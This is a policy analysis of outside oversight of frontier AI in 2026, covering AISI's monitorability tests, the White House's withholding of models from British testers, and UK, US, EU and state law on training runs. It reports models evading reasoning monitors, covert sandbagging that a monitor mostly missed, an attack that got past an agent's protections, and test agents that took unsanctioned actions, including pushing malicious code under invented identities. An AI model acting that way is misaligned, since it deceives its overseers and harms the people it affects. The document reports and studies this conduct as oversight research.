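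One part of AISI's work concerned monitorability, which is how easily a person or another model can spot misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning and watching its actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of four tests, with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for comparison:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Maths with no written reasoning | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
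| Obeying an instruction about how to write its reasoning | 93% of samples | 48% of samples |
| Readability of its reasoning | Mostly understandable, with more unclear phrases | Less compressed |
| Summaries of reasoning missing in long simulated cyberattacks | Up to 80% | Not reported |

The maths figures are time horizons. AISI gave the models competition problems and estimated how long a problem, measured by the time a human would need, each model could solve in half of its attempts without writing out its reasoning. Astra's figure is almost nine times Sol's. A model that can do half an hour of human work without writing it down is harder to monitor by reading its reasoning, because it can do more that the written reasoning doesn't show. AISI cautioned that Astra's figure might be too high if its training data included some of the problems.

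The second test measured how well a model controls its own reasoning. OpenAI ran a similar test, with instructions such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. On passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra scored 61% and Sol scored 16%. These scores differ from AISI's, presumably because the tasks and lengths did, but both teams found a steep rise.

AISI concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. AISI had not tested whether Astra does so, and it made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall. It could not complete any monitorability tests in which Astra works as an agent, using tools over many steps.

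OpenAI had time to run such tests itself. When it told Astra to secretly sabotage a code base, a specialised monitor that could see both reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt. When it told Astra to secretly underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI admitted that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably. Outsiders have to rely on the company for the most direct evidence on this, which is uncomfortable because a model that can underperform unnoticed can also make AISI's own tests unreliable.

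OpenAI published AISI's findings, including the limitations, and released Astra the same day. It wrote that it would not accept further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned. It had also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to outside customers' use of Astra with tools. It is hard to tell how much of this, if any, came from AISI.

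The effect is much clearer when testers find an ordinary security flaw. In 2025 CAISI found two in ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that got past its protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day. Astra's control over its own reasoning resulted from its training, and OpenAI could hardly have removed it in a day. To influence that kind of property, an outsider needs to get involved before the training run, or at least during it.

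After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August, six days before it published AISI's results on the current version. OpenAI listed the new security requirements for such runs but named no outside reviewer of the decision to restart. That decision is close to what a prospective review would cover, but AISI was examining the finished model at about the same time.

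Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous. A reviewer of training plans would need more access, information and time than these evaluators get.

### How AISI lost access and got it back

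In June 2026, the US government imposed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. According to Jones, the Commerce Department was worried that people could bypass the models' guardrails. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in July.

AISI had tested earlier models in this family. In April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, AISI found that the preview version of Mythos was the first model to finish its 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how AISI later tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off, in work that led to an incident disclosed in August.

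On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, apparently the first time it had left AISI out. The Financial Times broke the story and reported that similar American organisations did get access, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI let AISI test Astra before its launch on 3 September, so American companies were not withholding access as a group at that point.

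AISI almost certainly had no access to Mythos 5.1. In its launch announcement, Anthropic limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations", and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged the lack of access. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision, but it wrote that it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible, which suggests that the government had some say.

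Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The Reuters account in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), describes Politico's sources as a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. The official gave a second reason: "Because they're American companies".

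The same official called this the policy for every new frontier model, which seems inconsistent with AISI's tests of Astra three weeks earlier. US testers may have finished with Astra by then, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed. Butcher (2026) goes further in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writing that a White House order in September prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. That sequence looks doubtful because the model came out on September 1. Anthropic may have followed an earlier request, guessed what the government wanted or made its own decision, but the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

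Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts a second Anthropic refusal that month, for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. The evidence for a second refusal is weaker because it depends on the report of the White House's request, and neither company confirmed to Kelly that it had withheld these models from AISI.

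On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request. Butcher credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister. Developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), but they were not obliged to.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which was released 40 days before the reported reversal. Opus 5.5 and the two smaller GPT-6 models had been on the market for nearly three weeks by then, so if AISI had not already tested them, it had lost the chance to do so before release. The episode depended on informal requests between governments and companies, and AISI had no formal way to contest any of it.

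ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was also affected. It began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but still had no access to 5.1.

### Would a company share its training plan?

Companies would be much more reluctant to share a training plan than a finished model. Rivals can query a new model from launch day, so an institute that sees it two weeks early only has to keep a secret for those two weeks. A plan contains the data mixture, the training methods and the results of the small runs behind the forecasts, which may stay valuable for several generations of models. A competitor that learned a particular mixture works could copy it and skip months of experiments.

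The most valuable secrets, above all the small runs, are also the ones a reviewer most needs. The arrangements for security, checkpoint tests and stopping reveal much less about how to build a better model, so a company with some goodwill might share that part of the plan. OpenAI has already let AISI's testers study unreleased safeguards, and a description of who can copy the weights is not obviously more sensitive.

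Companies sometimes publish facts about training that they once guarded, such as the loss figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. But each company chose which figures to publish, and a rival can't learn from a loss curve how to reproduce it. Some companies now host embedded assessors, outside evaluators with access close to an employee's, so they evidently don't expect every outsider to leak secrets. However, an assessor from a non-profit works under terms that the company has agreed to, and can't impose export controls.

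Only part of the White House's September objection would apply to a training plan. There would be no need to secure US systems first, because nobody can break into an American network with a document about a model that does not exist yet. The argument that these are American companies would still apply fully. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and The Next Web adds that testing by a British-led network could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. If so, a British verdict on an American training plan would certainly look like one too.

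So CAISI is more likely than AISI to see a training plan, though AISI may be better equipped to review one. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

Companies have reasons to share. Outside testers find problems that company staff miss, such as the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release. Governments also hold classified knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers that would help a company decide which capabilities to worry about and how well to protect the weights. Finally, a company that publishes an institute's findings looks more trustworthy than one that evaluates its own models.

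An early warning can also save money. The earlier example run, with 50,000 chips for 69 days, uses about 83 million chip-hours, which comes to roughly $166 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. A company that intends to act on a warning of a serious problem would much rather get it before spending this money than afterwards.

A two-month review could cost the company about as much, around $144 million, if the same chips sat idle. In practice the company would find other work for them, but it would still fall behind any rival that started training without a review. Because a voluntary review delays only the companies that take part, it is difficult for any one company to go first.

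Companies would also worry about how the government might use their plans. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, raised the concerns behind June's export restrictions. Nothing public shows that CAISI's tests led to those restrictions, but a frank forecast of dangerous capabilities could reach officials who can cut off a company's foreign customers. The forecast could also be used in a lawsuit as proof that the company knew of a danger and went ahead. Both risks would push companies to share vague plans or none.

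How a company weighs all this will probably depend on what it expects the reviewer to conclude. A company with strong security and an unremarkable run has little to fear from a review and may gain some credit. A company planning a more worrying run has the most to lose, and under a voluntary system it can keep the plan to itself. Public support for regulation doesn't guarantee cooperation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments to "pace the frontier" in September, the same month his company released a model without showing it to AISI.

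Commenting on AISI, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said that an institute relying on models that companies volunteer "has no teeth", and he wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. A reviewer of training plans would be even weaker, because its most useful verdicts would be objections, and each objection would give the company a reason not to submit its next plan.

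## What the UK and US institutes can demand in law

AISI and CAISI cannot order a company to hand over a finished model, let alone a training plan. Companies give them access under voluntary agreements that they could leave. The UK and US governments have more power, and the US used some of it in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models. So whether anyone could lawfully demand a training plan depends on ministers and officials as well as the institutes.

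### AISI has no statute

AISI is a group of civil servants inside the Cabinet Office, with no separate legal existence. Ministers set it up in 2023 without an Act of Parliament, and have since renamed it and moved it between departments in the same way. A British department can do most things an ordinary person can do, so AISI can sign an agreement with a company and test whatever the company sends. It would need powers from Parliament to compel anyone. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has such powers under the Online Safety Act 2023, and can require an online platform to provide information and fine one that refuses.

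The lack of a statute might also worry a company that wanted to cooperate. Acts that set up regulators often make it a crime for staff to leak what companies tell them, while AISI has to rely on contracts and the general law on official secrets. Because AISI is part of a government department, anyone could ask it for a company's training plan under the Freedom of Information Act. The exemptions for trade secrets and confidential information would very probably protect the plan, but that would depend on how an official, and perhaps later a tribunal, interpreted them.

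### The law Britain promised

Britain still has no law setting binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models, though Labour promised such rules in the manifesto on which it won the 2024 election. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers. He expected to legislate within about a year. Ministers delayed the bill in early 2025, reportedly to align with the new Trump administration, and by that summer they were discussing a broader bill that was at least another year away.

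Kyle's bill would have helped a reviewer of training plans only modestly. The agreements he wanted to make binding covered model testing, so companies could still have withheld their plans. But the bill would also have created a statutory body, whose powers Parliament could have extended fairly easily, whereas today Parliament would have to create the body first.

By August 2026, Narayan, the UK's AI minister, was defending voluntary testing but would not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He had told MPs on 8 July that AISI already received the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. That was a reasonable argument for voluntary testing until, less than two months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without involving AISI.

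Incidents that summer strengthened the case for a law, though not obviously for one about releases. In 122 test runs in late July, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents, 17 of them by agents running on Mythos 5. eWeek describes one agent that invented online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. In his *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan wrote that all the reported incidents, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic, arose in testing or development environments. A duty to test models before release would therefore have done little to prevent them. Rules on how companies contain models during development would be more useful, and a good training plan would describe those containment measures.

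Narayan listed the government's measures as £115 million for AI biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, and a bill on the cyber defences of critical services such as health and energy. He did not include compulsory testing. He promised to consider whether a forthcoming statutory code of practice should cover autonomous AI, with AISI supplying evidence and expertise. That could give AISI some influence over binding rules, but it would not give AISI any power of its own.

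### The superintelligence bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill a day later, but the government refused to back it. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers did not think a ban was the "right approach", although they were exploring narrower action on national security risks.

ControlAI, the campaign group behind the bill, has published a draft called the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which may differ from Sobel's version. The draft would require the secretary of state to regulate how developers filter training data. Further regulations would stop developers from rewarding a model for behaviour that builds certain skills, such as hacking and manipulating people. Breaking these regulations would be a crime, with a fine that could depend on worldwide turnover. Designated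 suppliers of computing power would have to record who was using it and, as far as they knew, what for.

A reviewer could check a lot of this from a training plan. But the draft relies mainly on general rules and criminal penalties, so a company would not need approval before a particular run. It gives the powers to the secretary of state rather than AISI. Its stated purpose is to control development within the United Kingdom, but most frontier companies are American or Chinese. It is also understandable that ministers balked, because anyone who intentionally worked on automating AI research, as the leading companies already do to some degree, could face life in prison.

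### What Parliament's committees want

Two parliamentary committees have asked for something less drastic than a ban. Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called on 14 September for a new law and an oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) says some of the problems with existing protections arise during design and development, before anyone deploys a system.

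Liam Byrne's committee dealt more directly with AISI. On 18 November it published the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which Byrne has also described to the Liaison Committee, the group of committee chairs that questions the prime minister. The MPs, who come from three parties, praised AISI's work but listed ten gaps in the British framework and made recommendations on each. For a reviewer of training plans, the most important gaps are these:

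- nobody has statutory powers to get access to models
- there are too few controls on training, containment and internal use before release
- nobody has the power to restrict or halt deployment

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants AISI's voluntary cooperation with companies and its access to talent "protected and strengthened". But it warned that cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's. That last problem would arise in any review that ended in an objection. The committee also wants government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. This suggests that AISI would examine a model or plan and a minister would decide what to do about it.

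The committee's list goes further than Kyle's bill because it includes training. However, the missing power it identifies is the power to halt deployment, so a worrying training run might face new controls without anyone being able to forbid it. The committee also proposes a general duty on developers to prevent harm, which could affect training indirectly because a company would want evidence that it had considered the danger beforehand.

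Ministers normally reply to a committee within two months, but Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, has already rejected a testing law, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He was speaking on the BBC on 6 December, the day after Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release, as happens with safety assessments in aviation and medicine. Reynolds argued that a British law could cut the country off from technology developed overseas, including what it needs to deal with the risks. The government would rather seek international safeguards during its G20 presidency in 2027, though Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has kept the option of acting sooner.

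This position is softer than it may sound, because Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Reynolds has a point, particularly about training plans. Britain could ban the sale of a model until the company had shown AISI the training plan. But it could not stop a run in Texas, and the company might just launch later in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which gives Britain a bit more leverage over it, but its parent company is American.

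Britain lost access to new models in September even though it had passed no law. A statute might not have prevented that, because the companies would have had to choose between a British legal duty and a White House request to hold models back. But it would have given AISI formal grounds to object and the companies a legal duty to cite in response to the request.

### CAISI and the June executive order

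CAISI's legal position is much like AISI's. The Commerce Department created it inside NIST by administrative decision, and it relies on NIST's general powers to do research, develop measurements and voluntary standards, and sign agreements with companies. NIST is not a regulator, and none of these powers lets CAISI demand a training plan.

A US president can demand more without a new law. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, that made companies report plans to train very large models to the government. The companies did not need permission to begin training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

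Trump's own approach is voluntary. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber capabilities. The departments also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model has reached that threshold after consulting the national cyber director and other officials.

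The same departments had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company can ask the government whether a model "under development" counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners. The company and the government together choose these partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so they can strengthen their defences. The government's access therefore begins well before a public launch.

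Industry pressure seems to have shaped this timetable. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of worries about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft had allowed up to 90 days of access, but some industry officials wanted only 14.

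The phrase "under development" is the closest the order comes to advance review. But officials need a model to run benchmarks on, so a company could get an early answer about a checkpoint but no useful answer before training begins. The benchmarks also cover only cyber capabilities, so the scheme would exclude a plan likely to produce a model with dangerous knowledge of biology but little skill at hacking.

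The order does not mention CAISI. The lead departments must consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director. BGR notes that even this consultation requirement was an addition to the May draft. CAISI may well help with the testing, but the order gives the decisive judgement to an intelligence agency.

Under Section 3(c), officials may not read the section as permission to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Development includes training, so no official could use the section as a legal basis for approving or refusing a run. However, the clause does not ban licensing itself. Congress could still require licences, and the White House text does not change any authority agencies have under other laws.

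Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight of model development. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) makes a similar point about the classified benchmarks and the review window, which are significant machinery for a voluntary scheme. If Congress made the scheme compulsory, the NSA would have a head start over CAISI.

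### A threshold that nobody outside can see

On 3 August, the first working day after the 60-day deadline, a White House official said the voluntary tests were final. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) adds that the official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results. The administration invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting about the tests the next day. It did not publish the framework.

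Some secrecy makes sense. A public set of hacking tests would help attackers, and companies could train their models to do well or badly on it. But a company can hardly forecast whether a planned model will cross a threshold it has never seen. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so they could give each company enough detail to plan. Outsiders still couldn't tell whether the threshold was sensible or whether the NSA applied it equally to every company.

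The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors, while government agencies make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. The July 2026 pathogen policy uses the same type of body for the same reason. The Federation admits that an extra assessor would add time and cost, but for plan review a second opinion seems worth it because the forecasts are so uncertain.

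### The White House Accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the companies are to put four layers of checks on their own work, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by the board. The accord also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed but called the accord only "a start".

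The White House set deadlines for this in December. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

Basu's account gives CAISI no role. Because CAISI is part of a standards agency, it would be a natural choice to write the minimum standards, and that may be its best chance to influence what happens before training. The standards could require a company's board to approve a written plan before each large run and an auditor to check afterwards that the company followed it. That would be a form of review before training, although the people deciding would work for the company and the auditor would depend on it for fees.

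"Morally binding" presumably means that no court would enforce the accord. A public promise still has some legal weight, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers about their practices. But a one-page agreement gives a regulator little detail to enforce.

### Power without a published rule

The American arrangements differ a lot in how much force they carry:

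| Arrangement | Who checks or decides | What it covers | Can a company decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | CAISI, with other agencies | Models before and after release | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA director, with other officials | Cyber capabilities of frontier models | Yes, on paper |
| White House Accord | Company teams, boards and hired auditors | Companies' internal controls | Yes, at some political cost |
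| Approval of early users, as reported in July | White House | Who gets new models first | Disputed |
| Export restrictions | Commerce Department | Foreign access to a model | No |

The government's role in approving early users is the hardest to establish. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had run their own early-access programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak, and now needed government approval for their partner lists. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, notes that the White House called participation "voluntary" but CNBC's sources disagreed. An official also denied that the White House approves releases.

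Both versions could be partly true. The June order already invited companies to choose trusted partners together with the government, and a company that feared the consequences of refusing might describe that invitation as an instruction. The fear would be reasonable, since the Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's models only weeks earlier. Companies with federal contracts have another reason to go along. TechTarget describes the order as "voluntary on paper" and warns that taking part may be an unofficial requirement for businesses that work with federal agencies.

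Officials could probably apply the same pressure to training. In late July Sam Altman visited the White House to discuss the tests and OpenAI's upcoming models, according to Rozen, so officials already hear something about models before the public does. An official in such a meeting could ask a company to postpone a run, add a security measure or show the plan to the NSA first. There is no public evidence that any official has done so, but a company that lets the White House influence its customer list might well agree.

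Export law is a more formal route. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. If the Commerce Department applied export controls to a company's training methods, the company could need licences to share them with some of its own foreign researchers. That would give officials considerable power over a training run, though Congress did not design export law for judging whether a training plan is safe.

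Informal pressure has some advantages. Officials can act within days and respond to a danger that no legislator foresaw. Companies may also be more willing to accept a private request than a public order, which they might challenge in court.

But a review of training plans would work badly without a published rule. A company preparing a run costing well over $100 million would not know what to put in the plan, how long to wait or what counted as approval. If officials objected, it would have no written reasons to answer and nowhere to appeal. Officials could be strict with a company that had annoyed the president and lenient with a friendly one, and outsiders would struggle to tell. Policy could also change depending on which officials were involved. The White House asked companies in September to withhold models from AISI and dropped the request in October, without publishing a rule either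 time.

### Whether cooperation is enough

In the White House text, the administration argues that America leads in AI because it has refused to stifle the industry with "overly burdensome regulation". On this view, working with companies gets security problems fixed without slowing anyone down, and a licensing system would mostly help China. There is decent evidence for the claim about working with companies. CAISI built its evaluations entirely through voluntary agreements, and OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. Companies may also be franker with testers who cannot punish them, and an agreement is easier to update than a statute when technology changes this fast.

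Critics reply that this depends on companies wanting the help. Companies are glad to hear about security flaws they can fix before launch, but they have much less reason to welcome advice to delay their next big run, and neither AISI nor CAISI could do anything if they ignored it. No such disagreement has publicly tested the voluntary system, so its good record with finished models is fairly weak evidence of how it would handle training plans.

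The best argument against compulsory review is probably that capability forecasts are often wrong. If a law gave CAISI the power to refuse runs now, CAISI would have to base decisions worth hundreds of millions of dollars on those forecasts. Congress or Parliament could avoid most of this problem by requiring companies to submit a plan and answer questions about it, while letting the institute refuse a run only for faults visible in the plan itself, such as weak security.

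## Laws and bills that reach training itself

No law now in force in the United States, the European Union or South Korea lets an official approve or refuse a training run before it starts. A reporting rule that the US Commerce Department drafted in 2024 but never finished is the closest any government has come to collecting training plans. The European Union has a weaker duty in force, and a draft bill in Washington could go further than both.

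### The revoked American rule

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", roughly, large general-purpose models that could help someone do serious harm. Companies had to report both planned and ongoing training. They also had to report who held the model weights, how they protected the training process from attackers, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, where people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The interim reporting threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>23</sup> for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

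In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed a permanent rule. A company would file a notice each quarter if it was carrying out a run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or planned to start one within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies.

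This would have given officials three to six months' notice of any run planned early enough, because filings were due every three months and each covered the next six. If the bureau had sent its questions straight away, it would have had the answers at least two months before the run began.

The example run from earlier, at 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, would have been just large enough to report. The rule had a separate threshold for clusters, set at more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. The example's cluster would not have met it, because 50,000 chips at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each have a theoretical maximum of half the threshold.

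The reports would have gone to export-control officials, not to the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). The bureau based the rule on the Defense Production Act and said it wanted to know whether American industry could supply what national defence needed. An official who thought a plan reckless could have warned colleagues, but the rule gave nobody the power to delay or change the run. Some critics thought even the reporting requirement went too far, because Congress wrote the Act to mobilise industry, not for routine oversight of software.

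The reporting duty rested on a presidential order, so a new president could end it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That ended the reporting programme, under which companies had started sending information in 2024. The bureau never issued a final rule.

### The EU's two-week notice

The EU AI Act is harder to undo because it is legislation. It puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The count is cumulative and includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the computing used to generate synthetic training data, so a company cannot leave out reinforcement learning.

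Under Article 52, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, companies can know before a run ends that it will meet the threshold, because training takes a lot of planning and they allocate computing power in advance. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission tells companies to estimate the total computing power before they start the main pre-training run.

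The example run's chips deliver 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP a second, so the run would pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on the sixth of its 69 days. A company that waited until then could notify the Commission as late as day 20. A company that finished its estimate on launch day would have until day 14, and one that made the estimate when it booked the chips might have to notify before training began.

In the notice, the company has to show that the model meets the threshold, and it may argue that the model still poses no systemic risk. It does not have to describe the data mixture, the reinforcement learning environments or the conditions for stopping the run. The run can continue while the Commission reads the notice.

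The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, adds detail to the Act, and companies can follow it to show they are meeting the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that accept the safety and security chapter write a framework, which sets out how they assess and reduce risk across all their largest models, and a report on each model.

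The framework comes closer to a training plan than anything else in European law. In it, the company must list the points during development at which it will run lighter tests, defined for example by how much computing the run has used, and estimate when it will build a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now. A company has four weeks from its notice to confirm the framework, and then five working days to give the AI Office a copy. If the company behind the example run had never written one and used all the time allowed, the Office would receive it around day 49 of 69. Established companies would already have a framework on file from earlier models, though it might contain nothing specific about the new run.

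Companies submit the model report much later, usually by the time they put the model on the market. Under the Code, companies should continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable, which leaves that decision about training to them.

The AI Office has much stronger powers than AISI or CAISI. It can demand documents and any further information it needs to check compliance, which could cover much of a training plan. If the documents are not enough or it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts, and that access may include source code. It can then require the company to reduce a serious risk, and the Commission can restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, more than three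 times the estimated chip cost of the example run.

None of this requires a company to get approval, or even a reply, from the AI Office before it starts training or launches a model. The strongest sanctions apply to the finished model's availability on the European market, so they affect training only indirectly. A company that expects to sell in Europe has a good reason not to train a model the Commission would later withdraw.

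The duties also depend on the model being offered in that market. A company that released a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, could argue that it had no duties to the AI Office.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It has had these powers for four months, which is too short to judge how it will use them, since EU investigations of large technology companies usually take years. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, mostly to delay the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment. It did not propose to remove the notice or the duties on the largest models.

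Staffing may limit the Office more than the law does. In 2025 it had over 125 people, but they also handled research funding, innovation policy and international work, and only one unit dealt with the safety of general-purpose models. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts helps a little, since it can alert the Office to a dangerous model. The Office could read a notice about FLOP in an afternoon, but it would need a specialist team to check the small runs behind a capability forecast.

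### The states and South Korea

US states acted before the federal government. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

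California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company counts as a frontier developer once it has begun training a model and intends to use that much computing. The developer in the example would therefore qualify on the first day of the run, although the run would not pass 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP until day 58.

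The main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The rules on internal use are the most relevant to training. The framework must cover the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company, and the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California would therefore learn something about a model months before the public saw it, but only after the model was ready to use internally.

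California officials cannot stop a run. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, less than 1% of what the example run would cost in chip time. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choices California makes in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. One such choice is how much detail officials expect in the quarterly summaries. A one-page summary that doesn't mention the next model would be of little use to anyone reviewing training.

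New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will create an office inside the state's financial regulator and require companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law, so it adds little oversight before training begins.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to identify and reduce risks throughout the life of an AI system whose training compute exceeded a threshold, and to send the results to the science ministry. The government set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and added conditions on how advanced and influential the system is. The ministry can order a company to correct a breach. But the largest fine is 30 million won, around $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

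Applied to the example run, the five instruments compare like this:

| Instrument | Trigger | What officials would receive before the run ended | Who would receive it | Power to stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US draft rule, abandoned in 2025 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | A notice three to six months before the start, then answers to questions | Bureau of Industry and Security | None |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | A notice by about day 14, and a general framework from companies that follow the Code | AI Office | No approval power; can act on risks and restrict sales |
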